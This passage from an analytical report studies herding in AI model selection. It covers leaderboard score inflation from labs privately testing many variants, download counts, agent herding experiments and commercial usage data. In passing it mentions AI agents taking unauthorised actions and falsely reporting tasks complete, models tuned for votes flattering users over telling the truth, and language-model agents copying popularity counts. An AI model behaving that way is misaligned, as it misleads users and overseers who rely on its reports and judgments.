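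The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the operators officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it got from visitors' votes on older questions, but the mix of questions changes over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1 percent of the total in April 2023 to nearly 16 percent in December 2024. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

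### Why the best of several scores is too high

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of multiple entries on the live site. They entered the same model twice without telling the operators, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, even though a 38-point lead means winning only about 55 percent of battles.

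Chance alone can produce gaps like the first one. Suppose a lab enters 20 equally good variants, and each has 1,000 battles against opponents of the same strength, with no ties. Each variant should win about 500, but luck will typically move the total up or down by 16 or so. The luckiest of the 20 will win about 530. If the lab publishes only that score, its model will appear about 21 points better than it is.

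The inflation grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes:

| Equally good variants entered | Expected inflation after 1,000 votes each | Expected inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 13 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 12 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

A 12-point difference in score would hardly change anyone's experience of a model, but it moves a model about three places in the ranking when four models are within 17 points of each other.

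Real variants also differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of the 20 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the winner would score about 39 points above the average variant, and about 35 of those points would reflect a true difference in quality. The lab would still have an unfair advantage over an equally good lab that entered one variant chosen at random, because the second lab had no chance to find its best variant.

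### The operators' reply

The size of this effect became the main point of dispute. The first version of the paper put the gain from private testing at about 100 points. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that this number depended entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. They also argued that the simulation failed to separate luck from real differences between variants, and that helping a lab find its best variant is part of what a benchmark is for. The revised paper simulates individual battles and puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50 points.

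LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, estimates in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table above. The two sides' figures differ mainly because the 50 points also include real differences between variants. LMArena correctly adds that the effect of luck fades as new visitors vote, but a lab announces its score on launch day.

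The operators have a good case on the first experiment, because the two scores, 1052 and 1069, are statistically indistinguishable given margins of error of about 20 points each. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a lab that is free to choose between them will still publish the higher one. The operators also stressed that they published scores only for models that labs had released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this doesn't address cherry-picking. He wanted a footnote beside each top model giving the number of variants the lab had tested and all their scores.

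On other points, the two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. LMArena says the researchers put the share of open models at 8.8 percent when it was 40.9 percent. The 8.8 percent covers only fully open-source models, and adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6 percent. LMArena also denies favouring large labs. It says any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and it had helped Cohere test nine. Large labs may have made more use of a rule that applied to everyone, but that has the same effect on the ranking as favouring them.

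Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in July 2025 the site began to give more weight to battles between rarely seen models, which widened the published margins of error. In September 2025 it started to discard votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also began to label scores "preliminary" for models that labs had tested anonymously, until enough new votes came in after release. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly hold, so readers can see when two models are effectively tied.

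Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses what Meta did. A lab that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Labs may still test several variants in private and withdraw the ones that do badly. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time, but the policy includes neither.

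### Eight researchers and their rankings

An inflated rank matters only if people act on it. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers at length about how they choose models. Three worked on language processing, two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student.

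Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from peers, and one estimated that 90 percent of their model use came from recommendations. They trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the labs. Several preferred to let others start using a new model first. One systems researcher chose ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in their lab.

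The cascade model describes this kind of waiting for others. But seven of the eight researchers also relied heavily on trying models themselves, sometimes on their own test sets, which works against a cascade. Recommendations can also work against one, because a colleague can explain what went wrong with the alternative. Once the researchers found a good enough model, they tended to keep it for later projects, which makes their first choice more important.

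Sadeghi and colleagues' central finding is that all eight participants distrusted leaderboards but used them anyway to roughly narrow their search. Their more detailed counts make this less clear. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study, and only three described using one as a filter. The interviewer showed participants examples of leaderboards, so some of the distrust may be a first reaction to something unfamiliar. The three language researchers had another reason to follow rankings, because reviewers of their papers expected comparisons with the leading models. This motive is closer to reputational herding than to a cascade.

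Interviews with eight people can show that a way of choosing exists and how people explain it, but not how common it is. The eight weren't a random sample of researchers, because the interviewer recruited them at one university and through personal contacts. The interviewer also knew some of them already and did all the coding alone. Even in a random sample, a result of seven out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 47 and nearly 100 percent. None of the eight was choosing on behalf of a company, where contracts, security reviews and managers would also play a part. People also may not know, or may not admit, how much a ranking influenced them.

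### Did buyers follow the inflated rank?

The available usage figures show no sign of a rush to Llama 4. They come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models and can count which ones they use. Willison reproduced its monthly ranking at the end of April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 1.21 trillion tokens, although it ranked only 20th on the Arena. Meta's older Llama 3.3 came seventh with 261 billion. His description of the top twelve doesn't mention Llama 4, but it skips fourth place, so a Llama 4 model could have been fourth.

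This is weak evidence that developers ignored the rank. Maverick held its high place unchallenged for only a few days of that month, and companies that ran the model on their own machines would not appear in OpenRouter's figures. Developers also had other reasons to hesitate. In a test of understanding stories 120,000 tokens long, Maverick answered 28 percent of questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 91 percent. A developer with long documents could have discovered this weakness quickly, whatever the Arena score was. But Maverick cost up to ten times less than GPT-4o, which should have attracted users.

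The ranking may have mattered more to investors and the press. The Logic reported that DeepSeek's models were climbing the Arena a few days before they set off a stock market panic in January 2025. It also cited Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst, who had argued that the Arena doesn't show whether a model suits business customers. Frosst had an interest in saying so, because Cohere's best model ranked 19th, but OpenRouter's figures also support his argument.

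Contrary evidence overturned Maverick's rank within about a week. A quick reversal would be expected in a cascade, but also if buyers were only following the same score. A consensus may never have formed, since nobody has shown that many developers chose Maverick before the reversal.

The correction was quick because the deception was easy to check. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and anyone could download the public model and compare its answers with those on the Arena. The gain from publishing the best of many scores is much harder for buyers and other outsiders to detect, because they never see the scores that a lab withdraws. Singh and colleagues had to collect battles for three months to count the private variants, and they still couldn't see most of the variants' scores.

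### Do votes reward flattery?

Tuning models to win votes may make them please people at the expense of telling the truth. A comment on the newsletter thezvi about Maverick's Arena answers described praising the user as the first step to winning there. The Arena's operators saw nothing wrong with tuning for votes in general. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if it helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

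The evidence that voters reward flattery is thin. A blogger, ascl1u, tried to predict the winners of Arena battles from the style of the answers alone. Longer answers won more often, and length was by far the best predictor, followed by bold text and paragraph structure. A score for flattery had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.72). Style as a whole explained only about 4 percent of the variation in votes.

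This is one person's analysis, done without access to the text of the answers. Its measure might pick up stock compliments but would miss the more dangerous kind of flattery, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The analysis also covers battles between many different models, so it can't show what happens when a lab deliberately trains one model to win votes. Singh and colleagues did train models on Arena data, but they measured general knowledge and success on Arena prompts, not honesty.

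The visible changes in Maverick were length, formatting and emoticons, which fit the blogger's results better than they fit the theory about praise. None of these is a safety problem in itself. A safety-minded buyer faces a larger problem, because a vote on two short answers reveals little about how a model behaves when it works on its own. In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking for this behaviour, the Alignment Index, which uses real working sessions to track failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

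## Download counts on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models. Each model's page shows how many times people downloaded it in the past 30 days and how many users "liked" it, and the site also lists trending models. In the cascade model, counts like these can start a cascade by themselves. No published experiment seems to have hidden or altered the counts on Hugging Face, so the best causal evidence comes from other markets.

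### The music market

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, offered 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, a list of 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to any of the songs and download the ones they liked. One-fifth of them chose without seeing other people's choices. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where each person could see how many times earlier members of the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar people, large differences between them had to come from people influencing one another.

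The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world. The songs appeared in a grid in random order the first time and in a single column the second time. In the second run, people who could see the counts saw the most downloaded song at the top.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all of them. They measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's share of downloads in two worlds. If a song had 10 percent of downloads in one world and 2 percent in another, the gap would be 8 percentage points. In both experiments, success was more unequal and less predictable when people could see the counts, and both effects were larger with the sorted list.

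The group that chose independently provided a measure of each song's quality. The best songs rarely did badly in the other groups and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Small download counts were enough to produce these effects. The totals Salganik and colleagues report average about 17 downloads per song in each world in the first experiment and 21 in the second. The median participant listened to only one song, so the counts could influence which songs people tried as well as which ones they downloaded. Something similar could easily happen on Hugging Face, where a developer can test only a tiny fraction of the models.

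The sorted list is harder to interpret because people tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, whether or not they care that it is popular. The two experiments also had different participants (36 percent were female in the first and 74 percent in the second). The first experiment is therefore the cleaner test of the counter itself, while the second is more like a site where users sort by downloads.

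Popularity information affects choices outside the laboratory too. *Long Tail or Steep Tail?* reports a field experiment on a website that lists wedding vendors. When customers could easily see how often earlier customers had clicked on each vendor, the most popular vendors became more popular.

Software is a closer parallel to AI models. *Informational Cascades and Software Adoption on the Internet* (2009) found that a program's adoption jumped or dropped when its download rank changed, and that user reviews had no effect on adoption of the most popular program. The cascade model predicts this, but a higher rank also makes a program easier to notice, which could itself increase adoption.

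### False counts and slow corrections

If download counts influence choices, someone could profit by faking them. Salganik and Watts tested the effect of false counts in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a later music experiment with 12,207 participants. They inverted the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the songs with the strongest appeal eventually regained their popularity.

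Researchers disagree about how often good products recover. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt reanalysed six earlier experiments in which the worse of two options, meaning the one fewer people would choose if neither was ahead, had a head start. The better option gained ground in all six. He then ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option ended up ahead in every trial.

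His explanation is that a worse option, A, stays ahead only if the next person's chance of choosing it is at least as high as its share of earlier choices. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose A if they saw no counts, but 95 of the first 100 people happen to choose it. If the next person weighs the count and her own preference equally, her chance of choosing A is 55 percent, halfway between 15 and 95. A's share therefore falls, which weakens the signal for the people after her.

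The correction can take a long time. In this example, the better option would take the overall lead after about 520 people had chosen. If people gave the count nine times as much weight as their own preferences, it would take about 390,000 people, and an AI model could be obsolete by then.

Van de Rijt also limits his argument to markets where popularity doesn't make a product more useful and where unpopular products are easy to find. Hugging Face meets neither condition very well. Popular models attract more tools and adaptations, and few people will scroll through nearly two million models to find an overlooked one.

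### What a download measures

The most detailed study of Hugging Face downloads is *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which uses the site's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. The researchers left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6 percent of all downloads.

The logs count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The public counters are less precise. Even with the daily limit, a company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the count, while a script that downloads the same model every day adds 365 a year. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, automatically downloaded OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone was using, for its software tests.

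To reduce this distortion, the researchers counted a download only if the model was less than a year old. The ten most downloaded entries of all time still include "misc" and "dependencies", which sound more like files that software fetches than models that people choose.

These filters were designed for automatic downloads of old models, and they wouldn't stop someone from inflating the count of a new one. If 34 users each downloaded a model once a day for 30 days, its count would pass 1,000. The study doesn't estimate how many downloads are fake. But the experiment with the inverted ranking suggests that a false count can attract real users, at least for products that are neither the best nor the worst.

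Downloads can also make the wrong developer look popular. Groups such as lmstudio-community repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Three of these groups accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Someone who downloads a repackaged copy has chosen the underlying model, but may have considered only the models that the group had repackaged.

### Who led, and for how long

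*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. If one developer had half of all downloads and two others had a quarter each, the index would be 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375. A monopoly would score 1. The index depends mostly on the largest developers' shares, while the Gini coefficient depends on the whole distribution.

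Concentration fell for several years and then began to rise again in 2025:

| Period | Who led | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2022 | Google, Meta and OpenAI, with 40–60% of downloads between them | High: the top 100 developers had over 90% |
| Late 2022 to early 2024 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the many people who adapted it | Falling: the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to over 50% |
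| Late 2024 to August 2025 | Repackaging groups and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen | Rising: DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14% |

The three American companies fell from about half of all downloads to a marginal share in roughly three years, so their early popularity didn't protect them for long. But the early leaders mostly offered small models for classifying text and images or making them searchable, while the later leaders offered models that generate images or text. People who wanted an image generator had little reason to copy someone who had chosen a text classifier.

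It is harder to tell how quickly one model displaces another. The main analysis ignores downloads of models more than a year old, so every leader drops out after a year even if people still prefer it. Without that rule, models from the early period stay near the top for years, but the researchers attribute much of this to automatic downloads. Neither version shows how long developers choose to keep using a leading model.

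Concentration alone does not prove copying. DeepSeek's models may have attracted downloads because they were good, because they were in the news, or because popular tools supported them. The music experiment could separate copying from quality because one group never saw the counts, but Hugging Face has no such group. Low concentration would not rule out copying either. DeepSeek-R1, the most downloaded of the models released in the last year of the study, had only 2.8 percent of that year's downloads, but the total covers models for many different tasks. Developers could herd within each task without any one model dominating the site.

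Individual cases can at most suggest herding. Remyx AI's *Making Your Weights Great* reports that when the company announced SpaceThinker, a model for spatial reasoning, its older model SpaceQwen went from about 1,000 downloads a month to more than 30,000 over a weekend, even though SpaceThinker had better documentation and SpaceQwen's page pointed to it. Remyx AI attributes the surge to SpaceQwen's already higher download count. That may be right, but the company had no comparison group, and automated downloads could have produced the same surge.

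In a sample of the most downloaded models, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2025. This trend bears on safety because developers were increasingly downloading models that outsiders could not fully inspect. The newer and more capable models tended to come with less information, so the trend doesn't mean that developers preferred secrecy.

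### Do popular models document their risks?

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether popular models are properly documented. The researchers examined model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, as of June 2024. The site's template includes sections for test results and for "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". The researchers used a scanner to check whether developers had filled in these sections, ignoring placeholder text such as "More information needed".

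Of 456,545 ready-to-use models, 15.9 percent had any evaluation results and only 2.2 percent documented any risks.

The researchers limited their main analysis to 7,092 models whose size was known and whose training data was available on the site. Of these, 7.9 percent documented risks. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant, and measured popularity by likes, not downloads.

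More popular models were slightly more likely to document risks. An increase of one standard deviation in likes, on an adjusted scale, was associated with 19 percent higher odds, enough to raise an average model's chance of documenting risks from 7.9 to about 9.2 percent. The result wasn't statistically significant on the original scale, and a second measure of popularity, the number of apps on the site that used the model, had no detectable effect. Published evaluations were a much stronger predictor. Models whose developers had published one had about 2.5 times the odds of documenting risks.

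The pattern was different among 789 models that had also competed on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models by their average score on six benchmarks. Likes had no statistically significant effect, and models with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53 percent lower odds of having it, which would reduce an average model's chance from 8.7 to about 4 percent. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competing for rank draws attention away from risks. The estimate is uncertain because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk documentation and the regression had 24 variables.

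So likes are a poor guide to whether a model's documentation covers its risks, and a high rank may be misleading. The weak link with likes doesn't show that users reward documentation, because developers may take more care over a model card once the model becomes popular. The study also checked only whether the section contained text, not whether the text was accurate or the model was safe. The sample was limited to models that came with their training data, which excludes famous ones such as Llama and DeepSeek-R1, so the results may not apply to the models that most developers consider first.

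### When AI agents follow the counter

Developers may increasingly leave the choice of models and tools to AI agents. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the music experiment with agents in place of people, once for each of 13 language models. It used 168,480 agents in all and compared the results with the original human data.

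The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they could not hear. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. For each language model, one group of 1,440 agents worked without seeing any recommendation counts. Sixteen groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, and half of those groups also saw the list sorted by popularity.

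To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a group that saw the counts (p) with its share in a group that didn't (q). They added up p × log(p/q) over all the songs. The total is 0 if the counts make no difference and grows as the shares move further apart. All 13 models herded. On average, the agents' choices moved about nine times as far as people's when the list was in random order, and four times as far when it was sorted.

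More capable models herded less. The correlation between herding and a model's score on a general capability index was −0.85 with the sorted list and −0.55 with the random order, the latter just short of statistical significance. GPT-5 herded about as much as people did with the sorted list, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, herded more than eight times as much. All 13 models are older than the best ones now available, so current agents may herd less on a task this simple.

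In 15 of the 16 human worlds, later choices were closer to the independent ranking than earlier ones, which suggests that people corrected some of their mistakes. The agents herded less but showed no consistent improvement, and with the sorted list their average change was close to zero.

The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to real songs, could try as many as they liked, and were more strongly drawn to the top of the list. Hashemi and colleagues also did not test model selection. An agent choosing a model could run each candidate on its owner's work, which might make a large difference, because a song has no correct answer to check. Agents herded less, but still herded, when they could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four.

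## Usage and spending data, 2025 and 2026

Records of paid use are a better guide to what buyers choose than Hugging Face downloads, which are free and may never be used. Three companies publish such records for 2025 and 2026. OpenRouter and Vercel run gateways, which pass developers' requests to many models. Ramp issues corporate cards and handles invoices for American businesses, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay.

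None of the three knows what buyers found when they tested models, so their records can't prove that anyone ignored contrary evidence. But a cascade should leave traces. Buyers with similar needs would nearly all use the same model, and few would bother to keep a second one. Minor news could then move most of them at once, in the same direction. Other causes of convergence should leave different traces:

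| Cause | What usage and spending data should show |
|---|---|
| Information cascade | Similar buyers all use one model until minor news moves most of them together |
| Same public signal | Use follows the leaderboard and changes when the scores change |
| Network benefits | Buyers stay with a popular model even after a clearly better one appears |
| Reputation with bosses | Companies stick to the best-known labs more than individual developers do |
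| A better product | Buyers stay after trying it and will pay more for it |

### Rankings and use on OpenRouter

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, compared Arena scores with OpenRouter traffic to learn whether a shared leaderboard leads labs to build interchangeable models. They began with a theoretical contest in which each lab divides its effort among skills such as coding, maths and writing, and an evaluator weights each skill. A lab's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, weighted by skill, minus the cost of its effort. Labs may differ in how much skill they get from the same effort.

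If every lab is equally good at producing every skill, they can all end up with the same model. Labs with different strengths may specialise instead. In one example, two labs with different strengths compete on two equally weighted skills, and each gets four times as much from effort on its stronger skill as on its weaker one. Each puts all its effort into its stronger skill, winning two-thirds of comparisons on that skill and a third on the other. Neither gains by changing, because a little more effort on the stronger skill would return only as much as the lab puts in, and effort on the weaker skill would return half as much as it puts in.

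The evaluator's weights can also lead labs with quite different strengths to develop nearly the same mix of skills, as in a second example where one skill counts for almost twice as much as the other. Raman and colleagues write about skills in general, but their formula also applies to safety. A lab in this contest spends nothing on a skill that carries no weight, so if a leaderboard ignores safety, any improvement in safety has to come as a by-product of other work or from motives outside the contest.

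The data cover the Arena scores of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, in eight categories such as coding and creative writing. Labs caught up with one another, and for every 10 points further a lab was behind its best rival in a category, its next flagship model gained 4.8 points more in that category. A lab whose model scored low by chance would also seem to catch up, but a separate check suggests that chance explains only about one of those 4.8 points. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66 percent.

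Models from OpenAI and Anthropic remained relatively strong at following instructions and handling long queries, and those from Google and Meta at creative writing and long conversations. These differences have recently shrunk.

The OpenRouter data include daily figures for 408 models from January 2025 to September 2026. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader took 70 percent of the observed tokens. Use still spread across more labs and models, with the "effective number" of labs rising 2.7-fold and that of models 2.4-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

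The effective number is 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of squared market shares that also appeared in the Hugging Face study. Suppose one lab has 70 percent of the traffic and three others have 10 percent each. The index is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52, so the effective number is 1.9, which means the market is about as concentrated as one with two equal labs. If all four had 25 percent, the effective number would be 4, roughly double, even though no lab had entered or left.

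A rise of 2.7 times is hard to reconcile with a herd that gathers around one lab and stays there, but it is weaker evidence against short-lived herds. If every developer used lab A in the first week of a month, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth, each lab's monthly share would be 25 percent and the effective number would be 4, even though all the developers had moved together every week.

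Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this, since competition and model development change together. They also note that some OpenRouter traffic goes through tools that choose a model automatically. If one such tool changes its rule, many customers' requests move at once, even though none of those customers copied anyone. A tool that spreads requests across models would raise the effective number without changing what any developer believes.

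### Near the top, but seldom the very best

The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the 70 percent is a share of all tokens or only of tokens from models with an Arena score. The researchers could match only 213 of the 408 OpenRouter models to a score, and these accounted for 71 percent of all tokens. If the 70 percent is a share of matched tokens, models near the top took about half of the total. An appendix describes counting every unmatched token as outside the band, in which case models near the top must have taken almost all the matched tokens.

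A band of 150 points is also wide. By the Arena's formula, the leader beats a model at the bottom of the band only 70 percent of the time. The band probably holds dozens of models, because so many now score close to the leader. A developer could choose almost at random among well-known recent models and often pick one in the band.

*Model Release Exhaustion*, a post on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, seems to reach the opposite result using data from the same gateway. It estimates that about 84 percent of OpenRouter tokens go to models other than the very best, as measured by the Artificial Analysis index, which combines scores on many tests. In one week of August 2026, the models that carried most of the traffic scored on average about 23 percent below the best model overall and about 10 percent below the best on OpenRouter. Their average price was about 50 cents per million tokens, compared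 with $20 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Both findings can be true, because Arena visitors can like a model nearly as much as the leader even if it does much worse on difficult tests. Most tokens seem to go to models that are good, cheap and somewhat below the best. This counts against the simplest form of leaderboard herding, in which everyone buys the top-ranked model. The pattern also fits interviews by Sadeghi and colleagues, in which some researchers described using rankings as a rough filter before looking at anything else.

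OpenRouter's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from a lab. *Model Release Exhaustion* acknowledges this bias, which matters most for the leading models, because a company that wants OpenAI's or Anthropic's best model can easily buy it directly. OpenRouter is a broker that earns roughly 5 percent of what customers spend on tokens, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, and it attracts people who want a wide choice of models and a low price.

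### How long a model lasts on Vercel

Buyers on Vercel's gateway change models quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that models there now have a half-life of six weeks, and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. "Half-life" could mean that a model loses half its traffic every six weeks, or that half of all traffic goes to models less than six weeks old. If releases are steady and each model's traffic halves every six weeks from launch, both are true, and about 63 percent of traffic goes to models less than two months old, which fits Cawley's other figure.

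On the same assumptions, 95 percent of traffic would go to models less than six months old. Vercel's report *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives a lower figure for July, when 81 percent of tokens ran on models that had not been on the gateway six months earlier. That would correspond to a half-life of about 11 weeks. The difference may be because turnover sped up by the autumn, or because a few old models keep their users while most lose theirs quickly. These conversions are rough, since real models also tend to gain users for a while before they lose them.

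Another post on Tunguz's blog, *The AI Colander* (2026), estimates that even the models with the best retention keep only about 40 percent of their customers by the fifth month, while business software typically keeps about 90 percent. It also estimates that a leading model stays in first place for an average of 41 days, or about six weeks, so buyers may be switching models about as often as the lead changes. They could be following the rankings or finding out for themselves that the new model is better.

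Much of this movement is between models from the same lab. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers the seven months to April 2026, shows that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had taken over most of the traffic to Anthropic's Sonnet models by its first full month. Developers switched by choice, since the older versions were still available. A developer who always uses the newest Sonnet changes models several times a year without changing labs. Anthropic received more than 60 percent of spending on the gateway in every month Vercel had measured up to July 2026, even though its individual models were quickly replaced.

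This affects how much a lab loses from a delay. In the earlier worked example, a lab lost 118 from a four-week delay if buyers herded to a rival for half a year, and 46 if they reconsidered after six weeks. Buyers who try each new model as it appears are closer to the second case. But a lab whose customers wait for its next version might lose less than 46, because they may never leave. A model's half-life doesn't show whether its users moved to the same lab's next version or to another lab.

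Teams also moved in different directions on price, whereas a single herd would have moved in one. Vercel found that, among teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. A quarter of the teams cut their average price per token by more than 30 percent, while another quarter paid at least 20 percent more per token.

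However, the teams that cut their costs had typically been paying more than average, and those whose costs rose had been paying less, so both groups moved towards the middle. Teams would do this if they copied the typical customer, but also if they copied nobody and just had an unusually expensive or cheap month in June.

Vercel's customers may also be unusually ready to switch. Its gateway, which is bundled with its platform for building and hosting apps, lets developers change models with one line of code, so those who want to switch easily have a good reason to use it. A hospital or bank that spent months approving one lab's model probably switches less readily. Vercel advises its readers to plan for several models and design their software to route between them, which also promotes its own product.

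### Many models at once

In April 2026, Vercel found that teams with more than 10 million requests a month used 35 models on average, while teams with 1,000 to 10,000 used three. These teams send different jobs to different models. A cheap model might sort incoming messages, a stronger one handle difficult requests, and a third read screenshots.

The figure of 35 depends partly on Vercel's low threshold for regular use, which is at least 100 requests to a model in the month. A team that sends 1,000 requests can't reach that threshold with more than ten models, so part of the difference between small and large teams follows from the definition. A team that sends 10 million requests could send more than 99.9 percent of them to a single model and still count as a regular user of 35.

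Stronger evidence is that buyers use different labs for different kinds of work. In April, Anthropic handled 71 percent of the tokens in back-office work, such as processing documents, but only 7 percent in consumer apps, where Google led with 28 percent. Such varied needs weaken cascades, but back-office buyers could still have copied one another. They gave Anthropic 87 percent of their spending, as close to a uniform choice as anything in these records. Vercel's explanation is that mistakes in this work are expensive, so buyers pay for the model they trust most. Usage data can't show whether that trust came from testing or from Anthropic's popularity.

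Measured concentration also depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. In April, Google processed 38 percent of the gateway's tokens, Anthropic 26, OpenAI 13 and xAI 10, for an effective number of about four labs. Anthropic received 61 percent of spending, Google 21 and OpenAI 12, for an effective number of 2.3. Raman and colleagues count tokens, so revenue may have spread out across labs much less than their figure of 2.7 times suggests. A lab deciding how long to test has more reason to care about revenue than about tokens.

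Open-weight models widen the difference. Their share of tokens on the gateway was 11 percent in April, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). By August it was 56 percent, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026), and the average price per token had fallen by 23 percent in a month. But open-weight models accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). These shares imply that open-weight tokens cost, on average, about an eighth as much as other tokens.

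Price is enough to explain this large four-month shift, in which DeepSeek alone went from under 1 percent of tokens in April to a quarter in July. A developer can see that a token costs an eighth as much without knowing what anyone else has chosen, and can easily check whether the answers are good enough for simple work. Copying may have helped developers decide which cheap model to try first.

The clearest sign of a rush is the adoption of Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that the share of teams using Jev in its first 24 hours on the gateway was more than twice that of any other recent launch. Teams could not have tested the model thoroughly in a day or heard much from others who had, so publicity, curiosity and fashion are likelier causes, although a team running its own independent test would also begin with a first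 trial. Most teams still did not use Jev. It ranked first for reach in Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* for the three months to mid-November 2026, with 19 percent of teams, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 15.8 percent.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic in Ramp's records

Ramp's records show which labs businesses pay, whether or not they use a gateway. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. It counts a business as an AI user if it paid anything for AI during the month, so a $20 subscription counts as much as a million-dollar contract.

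The leading lab changed within a few months:

| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 9% | about 32% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The first row follows from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, which reports that Anthropic's share quadrupled in the year to April 2026 while OpenAI's hardly changed. The October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, by Ramp's lead economist (Kharazian, 2026).

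At first, most of Anthropic's new customers kept paying OpenAI. In January 2026, about 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and both labs lost about 4 percent of their customers a month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. OpenAI would have lost customers faster if many businesses had been leaving it for Anthropic. Ramp concluded that Anthropic's growth came from OpenAI customers who added a second supplier, rather than from first-time buyers of AI.

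By spring, the pattern was less clear. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52 percent of the customers who used either lab used both. If that figure describes April, it can be combined with the two labs' shares to show how the customers divided:

| Share of all businesses in Ramp's sample | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid both labs | 16% | 23% |
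| Paid only OpenAI | 20% | 10% |
| Paid only Anthropic | 4% | 12% |
| Paid neither | 61% | 56% |

(The columns add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.) The group paying only OpenAI shrank by half in three months. Some of those businesses must have added Anthropic, since the group paying both grew by seven points. But the group paying only Anthropic tripled, which adding a second supplier can't explain. The businesses that joined that group had either dropped OpenAI or paid neither lab before, and monthly totals don't show which.

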